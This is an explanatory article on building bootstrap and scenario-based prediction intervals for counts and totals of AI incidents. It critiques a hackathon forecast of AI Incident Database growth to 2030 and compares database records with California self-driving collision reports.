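# Bootstrap prediction intervals for AI incident and harm totals: methods from insurance and demography

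## What a prediction interval for a harm total has to include

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Anyone who forecasts the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause over several years, whether in incidents, deaths or dollars, needs one because the records are short and much depends on conditions that past data cannot determine, such as how fast AI use grows. Insurers who set money aside for claims and demographers who project deaths and populations face a similar problem. They use simulation, the bootstrap, and scenarios, which are stated sets of assumptions about the conditions that the data cannot determine. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron described in 1979, re-estimates a model on many artificial datasets, drawn from the data or from the fitted model, to show how much the results vary.

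### How many events, and how bad

If N events happen in a period and do harms X₁, X₂, …, X_N, the harm total is S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N. Both the number of events and the harm each will do are unknown in advance. Actuaries call this the collective risk model. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, gives a practical reason to separate the number of events (frequency) from their size (severity): each can change without the other. An insurer that lowers its underwriting standards to sell more policies may get more claims of the same size, while inflation makes claims larger but not more common. Similarly, a chatbot that doubles its users might have twice as many incidents of the same typical severity, whereas letting AI agents move money could raise the loss per incident even if the number of incidents stayed constant.

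The spread of a harm total can easily depend more on severity than on the number of events. Suppose a forecaster expects 60 events, each doing 2.65 units of harm. The number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, in which the variance equals the mean. The total then averages 159 units with a standard deviation of about 21. If instead 59 events in 60 do one unit of harm and the remaining one does 100, the total still averages 159, but its standard deviation is about 100. More than a third of such periods contain no large event, and a forecaster whose record came from one of them would expect a total of about 60. A bootstrap from that record would also be too low, because it resamples only events already in the record. This is why the bootstrap fails for heavy-tailed harms, where very large events are common enough to dominate the total.

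### An average versus an outcome

Suppose, ignoring severity, that a made-up record of five years has 7, 14, 10, 17 and 12 incidents, which is 60 in all, or 12 a year. Under the Poisson model, a 90% confidence interval for the average yearly rate runs from about 9.5 to 14.5. The 90% prediction interval for next year's count is wider, from about 6 to 18, because single years would scatter around the true rate even if it were exactly 12.

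*Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) makes the same distinction. A confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown parameter, while a prediction interval is for a future value that is itself random. More data narrows the confidence interval far more than the prediction interval. With 500 years of records instead of five, the confidence interval would narrow to within a quarter of an incident of 12, but the prediction interval for next year would still run from about 6 to 18.

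For a total over several years the arithmetic gets worse, in a way that matters a good deal for AI. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, give the variance of the forecast error for a Poisson count. If the record covers n years, the forecast covers m years and the yearly rate is λ, the variance is

λ(m + m²/n).

The first term, λm, is process uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if the forecaster knew the model and its parameters exactly. The second, λm²/n, is parameter uncertainty, which comes from estimating the rate from limited data. For next year, the terms are 12 and 2.4, so estimation error adds little. For the next five years, both are 60, and the 90% interval for the total is about 42 to 78.

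A forecaster who plugs in the rate of 12 and ignores the second term gets a narrower interval, 47 to 73, which would contain the actual total only about three times in four. Tian and colleagues warn that collecting more data does not by itself fix this, because for counts the plug-in method works only when the forecast period is short relative to the record. Chatfield is less concerned about parameter error, which in most time series is smaller than other errors, but makes an exception for series of fewer than about 50 observations, especially at long horizons, and yearly series of AI incident counts are far shorter than that.

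### The bootstrap on five numbers

The example is simple enough to have the formula above. The bootstrap gets nearly the same answer by repeated simulation, and it still works when the model is too complicated for a formula.

1. Resample. Draw five counts at random from the five in the record, with replacement, so that a year can come up twice or not at all. One draw might give 14, 7, 12, 14 and 17.
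2. Refit. The average of those five is 12.8 a year, where the real record gave 12.
3. Forecast. Five years at 12.8 a year makes 64.
4. Add random variation. Draw one count from a Poisson distribution with mean 64. Say it comes out at 57.
5. Repeat the first four steps 10,000 times, keeping the final count each time.
6. Sort the 10,000 totals and read off the 5th and 95th percentiles.

The resulting interval is about 43 to 78. Some people leave out the fourth step and get roughly 48 to 72, which is a confidence interval for the expected total, not a prediction interval. *GeoConformal prediction* (2024), a paper on spatial forecasting, also explains that percentiles of resampled parameters or average predictions reflect uncertainty about the model's parameters but leave out the scatter of individual observations.

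Each repeat must also use one refitted rate for all five future years. If the true rate is 14, it is 14 in all five years, so the error in the estimated rate accumulates. Treating the years as separate forecasts with independent errors would give about 46 to 74, which is too narrow. Adding up the endpoints of five yearly intervals would give about 29 to 91, which is too wide because it treats chance variation as going in the same direction every year.

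This recipe does not always improve coverage. Tian and colleagues call it the direct bootstrap, and they found that it covered no better than plugging in the estimate when predicting a single new observation from a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution for positive quantities). A variant called the calibration bootstrap did best in their simulations. It generates artificial pasts and futures in pairs, finds the percentile of the forecast at which each artificial future falls, and then adjusts the reported percentiles until the intervals contain the artificial futures as often as intended.

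All these versions fail when the record contains only zeros. If no event of some kind occurred in five years, the estimated rate is zero, every resample is all zeros, and the interval runs from zero to zero. Tian and colleagues describe a method that uses the split of events between past and future instead of an estimated rate. It gives a 95% upper bound of four events for the next five years, which is far more sensible than zero for kinds of AI harm that have not happened yet.

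### What to resample

The recipe drew whole observations without keeping their order. If the same five counts had risen each year, as 7, 10, 12, 14 and 17, the recipe would return the same interval, centred on 60, whereas a straight line fitted to them forecasts a total of 120 over the next five years.

One could instead resample pairs of years and counts, refitting the line each time. With only five points, this is risky. One resample in 625 repeats a single year five times, so no line can be fitted, and many others contain only two distinct years. Hesterberg (2014) describes a related problem in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calling it "just plain dangerous" to resample observations in regressions with several variables, because a rare category can drop out of a resample, or appear in only one or two cases and produce garbage results without any warning from the software.

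The usual way around this problem is to resample residuals, the gaps between the counts and the fitted line. The years stay fixed, and each artificial count is the fitted value plus a randomly drawn residual. Chatfield explains that statisticians prefer this method for time series because the observations depend on their order, whereas the fitted errors are hopefully close to independent. However, the method relies more heavily on the fitted model. *pintervals* (2026), which describes a software package for prediction intervals, applies the idea to errors on a separate calibration set. The intervals should have the right coverage only if that set is representative of the process and the errors are roughly independent and similarly distributed.

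In the rising series, every residual is smaller than half an incident. Poisson counts around 12 typically vary by three or four, so the line fits the five points suspiciously well, and intervals built from those residuals would be far too narrow. Part of this narrowing is systematic, because residual resampling shrinks the spread by a factor that Hesterberg gives as √((n − p)/n), where n is the number of points and p is the number of coefficients. For a straight line through five points, the factor is 0.77.

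The remaining option is to simulate from the fitted model, which is called the parametric bootstrap. The forecaster fits the line, draws a new Poisson count around each fitted value, refits, and continues as before. The amount of scatter then comes from the Poisson assumption instead of from only five residuals. Hesterberg leans towards this method for small samples, though it introduces bias if the assumed distribution is wrong. It seems the better choice for a short incident record, but a Poisson model assumes independent events, and one fault in a widely used AI system could cause hundreds of incidents at once.

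### Four sources of uncertainty

Switching from a flat rate to a rising line raised the forecast from 60 to 120, a far larger change than anything within either model produced. *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the forecasting blog Hyndsight, lists four sources of uncertainty in time-series forecasts: random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that generated the past data will continue. Scenarios are meant to address the last source.

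| Source | In the five-count example | Does resampling capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A true rate of 12 still gives 7 in one year and 17 in another | Only if each repeat adds a random draw |
| Parameter | The true rate could be 10 or 14 | Yes, though too narrowly in small samples |
| Model | Flat rate or rising line | No, unless each repeat also chooses the model afresh, and then only among the candidates on the list |
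| Scenario | AI use doubles, or a new law cuts it | No |

According to the post, most software allows for only the first source. The same author had earlier measured the effect of this on held-out data. For a common family of models based on exponential smoothing, nominal 95% intervals contained as few as 71% to 87% of the outcomes. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), lists much the same sources for economic forecasts and adds a mismeasured starting point, which causes errors that persist. A forecast of AI incidents has the same problem if reports of last year's incidents are still coming in, because it then starts from too low a level.

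The uncertainty that resampling misses can be large. Chatfield describes a case from the statistician David Draper, who compared ten econometric models for predicting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models often disagreed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the overall predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future within the selected model, the part that forecasters normally report. This is a single case, and oil prices were hard to forecast in the 1980s. But AI forecasts also depend on the choice of a growth curve, and Chatfield cites a study by Meade and Islam in which bootstrap intervals for growth curves were "far too narrow".

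The bootstrap does not detect this. Hesterberg fits a straight line to clearly curved data and bootstraps the fit. The resampled lines centre on the original line, so the bootstrap shows no sign of bias even though that line is wrong. Resampling measures how much a procedure's estimates would vary, even if the procedure is a poor choice for the data.

Resampling past counts cannot produce a scenario in which companies give AI agents ten times as much work. Actuaries use the term systemic risk for a change in conditions that moves many outcomes in the same direction at once. Such a change does not average out over a larger number of events. A forecaster can report a scenario-conditional interval, which holds only if a given scenario occurs, or a pooled interval, which combines the simulated outcomes of all scenarios, weighted by the probability assigned to each scenario. Those probabilities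 usually come from judgement, and resampling the record cannot supply them.

### What more draws buy

A simulated percentile is an estimate. With r draws, the standard error of the share of outcomes below a given point is about √(p(1 − p)/r), where p is that share. For the 95th percentile, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 draws, so the reported 95th percentile could easily be the 94.3rd or the 95.7th. With 100,000 draws, it falls to 0.07 points. In the five-count example, with 1,000 draws, the upper limit of 78 is uncertain by less than one incident.

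Efron advised in 1993 that 1,000 resamples are enough for intervals. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, and about 15,000 to be 95% sure that a tail meant to hold 2.5% of the resamples holds between 2.25% and 2.75%. Hesterberg reasons that the extra resamples take little computer time, and that two people with the same data should not reach different conclusions because of the random numbers.

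Beyond that, extra draws don't help. If the true rate in the example were 15 a year, a million resamples would still centre on 12, because that was the average over the five observed years. Running 100,000 simulations is therefore no evidence that a report's data are good. Extra draws also don't correct the bootstrap's tendency to understate spread in small samples. For an average of n observations, the spread is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), or about 11% for five. Hesterberg once taught the method to a British government department whose survey had two people in each subgroup, where the shortfall is 29%. Splitting a small incident record into many categories and resampling within each one risks the same problem. Drawing one observation fewer from each group corrects the shortfall for averages.

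### Coverage, and how to measure it

Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside intervals of a given kind. If 90% intervals contain only 75% of outcomes, they are too narrow. To estimate coverage, forecasters run a back-test, in which they forecast past periods using only earlier data and compare the forecasts with what happened. Chatfield describes an early example from 1971, in which Williams and Goodman forecast monthly counts of business telephone lines. They fitted their method to the first part of the series and forecast the rest, then moved one observation from the second part to the first and repeated the process. This gave them true forecast errors, which tend to be larger than the residuals of a model fitted to the same data.

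Early in the pandemic, *Learning as We Go* (2020) compared forecasts of daily COVID-19 deaths by state with the deaths that followed. As few as 24% of the initial model's 95% intervals contained the true value. Revised versions in April did much better, but a major update on 2 May made coverage seriously worse again, so good coverage in one version was a poor guide to coverage in the next.

High coverage can mislead as well. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) reports coverage of about 96% on average, and 100% for the median county, for forecasts of cumulative deaths seven days ahead. Many counties had few or no deaths early in the pandemic, so their totals were easy to cover, and the intervals were wide relative to the counts. A wide enough interval will cover any total, so a back-test has to report width as well as coverage.

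Coverage is hard to check for multi-year totals because there are few tests. *Learning as We Go* could treat coverage below 88% as significantly different from 95% because it had a forecast for every state at each date. A ten-year incident record gives one test of a five-year forecast, with five years to fit the model and five to check it. Starting the forecast a year earlier or later adds tests, but they mostly reuse the same years. Even five independent successes would be weak evidence that 90% intervals are correct. Correct intervals have a 59% chance of succeeding all five times, and intervals that really cover only 75% of outcomes still have a 24% chance.

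## A forecast of recorded AI incidents to 2030

In 2025 a team at an AI forecasting hackathon combined most of these methods to project how many incidents the AI Incident Database would record in each year to 2030, and compared its intervals with three past years. Recorded incidents are events entered in a public AI incident database, not every harmful event that occurred. The median forecast for 2030 was 1,902 incidents, with a 90% prediction interval of about 1,250 to 2,500. In a non-technical account in January 2026, the team described this as a 6- to 11-fold rise. The general approach is reasonable, but the 6- to 11-fold figure uses the wrong base year and the prediction interval is probably too narrow.

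### The yearly totals

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review the submissions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), this review improves the records but delays them, and coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The yearly total stayed under 100 until 2022. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the later totals from the AI Index: 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The total grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

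Other databases have very different totals. In April 2026, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) put the AI Incident Database at 1,460 incidents and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) at 9,218. The OECD monitor, which uses language models to sort events automatically, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Index reports for the AI Incident Database in all of 2025. Both series have risen steeply, so a forecast of growth in one might apply to the other, but a forecast of 1,902 incidents would not.

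What counts as one incident can vary even within one database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. If editors changed their practice before 2030, the recorded total could change greatly even if harm did not.

### How the team built the forecast

The team forecast the yearly total first and then divided it among seven kinds of risk. For the total it used Poisson regression, which treats each year's count as a Poisson draw around a mean that changes over time. In its simplest form, with a change of trend at 2021, the mean μ for year t is given by

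log μ(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − 2021).

A straight line on a log scale is constant percentage growth. The mean is multiplied by e^b each year up to 2021 and by e^(b+c) each year afterwards. The team added this hinge because recorded incidents rose markedly from about 2021. The team also let the curve bend slightly, with a penalty to keep it from following every irregularity in the data, and gave recent years more weight. The medians still grow by 43% to 45% each year from 2026 to 2030, so growth is close to exponential. The growth rate after the hinge depends on three complete years (2022, 2023 and 2024) and part of a fourth.

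The team estimated the 2025 total by dividing the incidents recorded so far by the share of the annual total that earlier years had typically reached by the same month. If that share was 80%, 240 recorded incidents would give a total of 300. This doesn't correct for incidents that enter the database long after they happen. The team also smoothed the forecast to remove dips, so it can't show a fall in the yearly total.

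The team simulated the intervals, using a residual bootstrap for parameter uncertainty. This method reassigns residuals between years, but a miss of two in an early year with few incidents is not interchangeable with a miss of 29 in 2023. The team does not say whether it rescaled the residuals.

For process uncertainty, the team simulated growth with a negative binomial distribution, which allows more scatter than a Poisson distribution. Its variance is μ + αμ² instead of μ, where α sets the amount of extra scatter. With a mean of 1,902 in 2030, Poisson scatter alone would give a 90% interval of about 1,830 to 1,974, roughly a ninth of the published width. Almost all of the published interval therefore reflects uncertainty about growth, which the team sized with a tuning factor.

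The team divided the total among kinds of risk using a multinomial logistic regression, which produces shares that add up to 100%. They gave extra weight to categories whose share had recently surged. The simulation then drew random shares around the forecast shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for sets of proportions.

| Year | AI Index total | Total in the team's data | Team's median forecast |
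|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 149 | |
| 2024 | 233 | 215 | |
| 2025 | 362 | | 302 |
| 2026 | | | 438 |
| 2027 | | | 628 |
| 2028 | | | 907 |
| 2029 | | | 1,318 |
| 2030 | | | 1,902 |

The medians for 2026 to 2030 add up to about 5,200 incidents. The team published intervals for single years but not the interval for the five-year total that a multi-year forecast would need.

The forecasts by category are harder to trust. The non-technical account lists misuse, misinformation and system safety failures as the fastest growing, but in the team's own table, system safety failures grow the slowest of the seven categories, rising about fivefold between 2024 and 2030. Socioeconomic and environmental harms rise from 4 to 82 over the same period, with the median jumping to 20 in the first year. Misuse, the largest category, falls from 83 to 76 in that year. The part-year data for 2025 might explain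 this, but the team also set minimum shares for each category and blended its forecast shares with equal ones, and both steps push small categories up.

### Six to eleven times what?

The headline figures come from dividing the limits of the 2030 interval, 1,250 and 2,500, by 215. The team describes 215 as the 2025 figure after scaling up the part-year data, but its table lists 215 as the count for 2024, and the back-test also uses it as the 2024 outcome. The median for 2025 is 302.

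So the 6- to 11-fold rise is over six years, not five. Dividing the same 2030 forecast by 302 gives a rise of roughly 4 to 8 times, and dividing it by the 362 incidents in the AI Index gives about 3.5 to 7 times. A regulator who planned staffing from the headline figure would therefore expect much faster growth than the model produced.

### Errors one year ahead

The team back-tested the model on 2022, 2023 and 2024 and compared the results with a naive baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent average growth.

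| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The baseline was closer in two of the three years, and the model was more accurate on average only because of 2024. The team acknowledges this but argues that accuracy matters most when incidents accelerate. That is fair, but this baseline will lag behind any steadily growing series. A three-year average is centred two years before the forecast year, and the baseline adds only one year of growth. At 44% annual growth, its forecast would be about 27% too low, and in 2024 it was 26% too low.

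A better baseline is to assume that the previous year's percentage growth repeats. Recorded incidents rose from 98 to 149 in 2023, and the same percentage growth would give 227 for 2024. That forecast is 12 too high, while the Poisson regression's was 11 too low. For 2024, at least, the more elaborate model was barely more accurate than this simple calculation.

The back-test also somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the model includes the 2021 hinge, and a forecaster at the end of that year could not have known that the trend had changed. Even with this advantage, all three forecasts were too low. None of them extended more than a year ahead, so the back-test provides little evidence about errors five years out.

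### Tuning the width

The team tuned the factor for growth uncertainty by checking how many of the three back-test years fell inside the 90% intervals. With a factor near 0.60, only 2023 fell outside. The team adopted 0.686, which put all three years inside, and called the result slightly conservative but well calibrated.

Three years are too few to support that description, because they can only produce coverage of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the team had fixed the width beforehand, intervals with true coverage of 90% would contain all three outcomes 73% of the time, and intervals with true coverage of 70% would still do so 34% of the time. Instead, the team widened the intervals until they contained all three outcomes, which guaranteed coverage of 100%.

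A more realistic figure for coverage is about 75%. The chosen width is close to the smallest that covers all three back-test errors. If next year's error is as likely as each of those to be the largest of the four, it will fall outside the interval one time in four. Under the same assumption, this kind of tuning would need nine back-test years to give 90% coverage.

The reported interval widths raise another problem. The team gives an average relative width of 1.682 for the one-year intervals but no formula. Relative width usually means the width divided by the forecast, which for 2030 is 1,250 divided by 1,902, or about 0.66. By that definition, the forecast would be about two and a half times as precise for 2030 as for one year ahead.

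This reading doesn't fit the back-test either. An interval of that width centred on the 2023 forecast of 120 would run from about 19 to 221, so even a slightly narrower one would easily include the outcome of 149. The team's slightly narrower interval did not include it. The numbers make more sense if 1.682 is the upper limit divided by the lower limit. The 2023 interval would then run from about 93 to 156, which is just wide enough to include the outcome.

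On that second reading, the ratio of the upper limit to the lower grows from about 1.7 one year ahead to 2.0 in 2030, still a surprisingly small increase. Part of the one-year spread is Poisson scatter, which does not build up over time, but errors in the growth rate do. If those errors were independent from year to year, the 90% interval after five years would be roughly 1,200 to 3,100 around the same median. If the growth rate were wrong in the same direction every year, the interval would be more like 650 to 5,500. These are rough calculations from one reported average, but the published upper limit of 2,500 looks too low in both cases, and the mismatch would be worse on the usual definition of relative width.

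### The score for 2025

The AI Index total for 2025 is 362, so the median forecast of 302 was 17% too low. The year should have been easy to forecast, because the team had part of its data when it made the forecast. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that recorded incidents in the ten months to October 2025 had passed the 2024 total. Assuming that the AI Index total would grow at the same rate as in 2024 would have given 364.

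The 2025 total has risen since the AI Index came out. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the AI Index series, warns that figures for past years change as the database grows. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, 41 of them dated 2025. These bring the 2025 total to at least about 400, which makes the forecast about 25% too low.

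Some of the increase reflects where the editors looked. Six of the 41 came from Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed manipulated media around an election and then searched back through local coverage. Forecasters could not have predicted that search by fitting a growth model to earlier totals.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the team. Its total for 2024 was 8% below the AI Index's, perhaps because it used only incidents that already had a risk label. If the 2025 shortfall were the same, the forecast of 302 should be compared with totals of about 334 and 372. It would still be too low, as it was in all three back-test years.

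Whether the interval succeeded for 2025 depends on these choices. If the 2025 interval had the same ratio of upper to lower limit as the back-test intervals, it would run from about 233 to 392. This range would contain 362 and both adjusted totals, but not 400.

With 362 incidents recorded in 2025, the count would now have to grow by an average of 28% to 47% a year to fall within the 2030 interval of 1,250 to 2,500. Growth was above that range in both 2024 and 2025. At 55% a year, the 2030 total would be about 3,240. If growth instead slowed steadily, from 45% in 2026 to 5% in 2030, the total would be about 1,070. Both totals are outside the interval, though neither growth path seems far-fetched.

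### What the interval leaves out

The team says that its model has incidents increasing indefinitely, whereas growth would probably level off once AI reached full adoption. It also left future policy out of the simulations and proposed policy scenarios as future work. It expected the EU AI Act to raise the number of recorded incidents at first, through better detection and reporting, and to reduce severe failures later. The interval therefore holds only if the growth seen since 2021 continues and no new law changes it much.

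Its other caveats are that the database contains only public incidents, that its definitions change, and that one person compiled half of the reports. If that person stopped or doubled their effort, the trend could change for reasons unrelated to AI.

The forecast also doesn't account for severity. In the May to July additions, a moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users by mistake counts as one incident, as does a name-reading system that reportedly skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. The team suggests that the number of news reports per incident might measure severity, but that number would probably reflect newsworthiness as much as harm.

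### Later forecasts

More recent forecasts of AI incident counts have been narrower in scope. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) forecasts self-driving car incidents over 12 months with a standard ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors. Some of the intervals included negative numbers of incidents, a common result of using symmetric errors for rare events. The data had 75 incidents in 128 months, and more than half of the months had none. A Poisson or negative binomial model, like the hackathon team's, cannot produce negative counts.

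Forecasts by people are another option. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked a crowd of forecasters how many healthcare-related events the OECD monitor would record from February to May 2026. The monitor had recorded 59 in the same months of 2024 and 103 in 2025, a rise of 75%. Early on, the crowd gave a 72.5% probability to a total between 105 and 134, or growth of 2% to 30%. Another 75% rise would have meant about 180 events, but the crowd gave only a 2% probability to a total of 165 or more. The hackathon model instead carried recent growth forward almost unchanged.

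## Recorded incidents and actual harm: self-driving cars in California

The hackathon team and the Good Judgment crowd both forecast how many incidents a database would record. That number depends on how many harmful events reach the database as well as how many occur, so even a perfect interval for it could be a poor estimate of the actual harm. California allows a rare comparison of the two because companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database and found little more agreement than chance would produce.

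### Two unknowns in one count

If N harmful events happen in a year and a database records each one with probability p, the expected recorded count R is

R = p × N.

Doubling either p or N doubles the count:

| | True events (N) | Chance of recording (p) | Expected count (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Year 2, if harm doubles | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Year 2, if recording doubles | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

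The scatter is the same too. If the true events follow a Poisson distribution and the database records each one independently with probability p, the recorded count is also Poisson, with mean pN. The 90% interval for year 2 runs from about 177 to 223 under either explanation, so resampling cannot distinguish between them.

Small changes in reporting can have a large effect on p. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it, and the database has to collect the report and accept it as within scope. If each filter lets through 60% of events, about 5% reach the database. At 67%, about 9% do, so the count nearly doubles.

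Sudden, dramatic events are more likely to pass the filters than slow ones. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes may never be recorded. If p, the probability that a harm is recorded, stayed constant, the recorded count would still show the correct growth rate, but if p rose by 10% a year, the count would grow by 61% over five years with no change in harm.

### Six phases and a kappa of 0.062

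Health officials often have to act before case counts are reliable, and they use broad phases of an epidemic to decide what to do. Abraham and colleagues adapted this idea to AI incidents, with rules that assign each month to a phase based on how far its count is from the average and whether the three-month trend is rising.

| Phase | Meaning | Rule for a month |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed an incident yet | No incidents |
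| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate | Well below average, rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Rising |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A persistently high rate | Well above average, not rising |
| Endemic, mitigated | A lower rate, with less severe harm | Near average, not rising |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents, with working controls | Well below average, not rising |

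The researchers applied the rules separately to the database and to the DMV reports. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two classifications achieve:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. (The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85.)

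The rules made a low score almost certain. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, which put them in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The DMV had no months in that phase, so those 46 could not match. The phases matched in a third of the other 39 months, and kappa for those months alone would be about 0.15, which is still poor but higher than 0.062.

The monthly counts are better evidence because they don't depend on the phases. Their correlation was 0.12, so each series accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

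Some of this mismatch arises because the two records cover different things. The DMV received up to 22 collision reports a month, many of them presumably minor, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The database's self-driving category also includes an incident involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, neither of which belongs in a collision register. A forecaster would not know this from the category's name alone.

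### Cruise and the effect of media attention

The self-driving company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian. In the DMV reports, Cruise had six to eight collisions a month before the suspension and almost none after it. In the AI Incident Database, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to media coverage, though it was well within what chance could produce. The database's counts did not reflect the loss of a large source of collisions.

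The researchers also looked for sudden shifts in the average level of each series. They found five in the DMV reports and three in the database, with only two in common. The shift nearest to Cruise's suspension appeared only in the DMV series.

They then read the incident reports instead of counting them. They excluded Teslas, which had human supervision, and focused on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mostly on the number of miles driven. They found three turning points in the reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

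According to the ICML conference abstract by Abraham and colleagues, expert reading recovers boundaries that the statistics miss. This is true of Cruise's exit, but the evidence is thin. The DMV series shifted in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months before the dates the readers chose for Cruise. The readers were apparently the researchers, not an independent panel that had not seen the DMV data. Their method identifies when deployment changed but does not count collisions, so it would help a forecaster write scenarios but would not provide a value for p.

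Mileage data could help distinguish an increase in driving from an increase in the danger per mile. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The incident count stayed flat while the rate appeared to fall, but the fall was not statistically significant. Some of the incidents also happened outside California, although the mileage covers only California.

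Deepfakes have no register to check against, so the researchers tried to adjust for media attention using Google searches. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88% more recorded incidents. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 15% fall to a fourfold rise, which is too wide for a useful correction. The databases also influence press coverage. The AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model", and within four days the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

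### What counts as one incident

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, but the OECD monitor requires an incident to lead to harm, directly or indirectly. The monitor lists events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards, and it contained 5,312 of them in spring 2026.

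The databases also find their material differently. People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and 123 named contributors account for 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD monitor takes groups of news articles from a commercial platform and processes them in four-day windows, so a follow-up article a week later can be counted as a second incident. It also picks up general stories about trends.

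These details can greatly change a growth rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used a language model to search the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, almost a tenfold rise. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

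The ratio between the databases' counts isn't fixed either. The OECD monitor had about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database overall. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,143 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database, a ratio of 24. Duplicates had been removed, which may have lowered the AI Incident Database figure if incidents in both databases were credited to the OECD monitor.

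Some cases have no correct count, even for careful human editors. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family. The second choice would make the count orders of magnitude higher for the same harm.

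### Recorded harm as a lower bound

One way to use such incomplete records is to treat them only as a minimum. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the harm on record sets a lower bound, and analysts look elsewhere for a best estimate. They grade its certainty by the source:

1. Direct measurement, such as vehicle crash filings.
2. A combination of partial sources and proxies.
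3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The self-harm case shows how far the lower bound can be from the estimate. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers used OpenAI's published usage and safety figures to estimate 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought support over suicide or self-harm rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third.

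The totals are probably too high, because the failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations and the researchers applied them to all such conversations. But even if the estimates were a hundred times too high, the incident count would be almost useless for estimating the scale of the harm.

The researchers graded this result "medium" confidence and gave no statistical interval. They ran a simulation using ranges they chose by judgement. They assumed a 95% chance that the true harm was within a factor of two of their estimate (2 to 8 million conversations for 2025), and used a factor of 1.5 for exposure. The simulation gave a 58.6% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, 9.8% that harm per conversation was rising, and 31.6% that the trends were too unclear to classify.

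The coverage of these percentages is unknown, because nobody has compared such judgements with outcomes. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimates are the exposure estimates multiplied by a failure rate, so an error in the number of conversations would affect both and largely cancel. The label "medium" seems to describe the evidence more fairly than 58.6%.

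### Severity scores do not add up

Calculating a harm total requires amounts, such as deaths or dollars. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* instead uses a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database in 13 categories of harm, each on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can count in several categories, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The scale excludes harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

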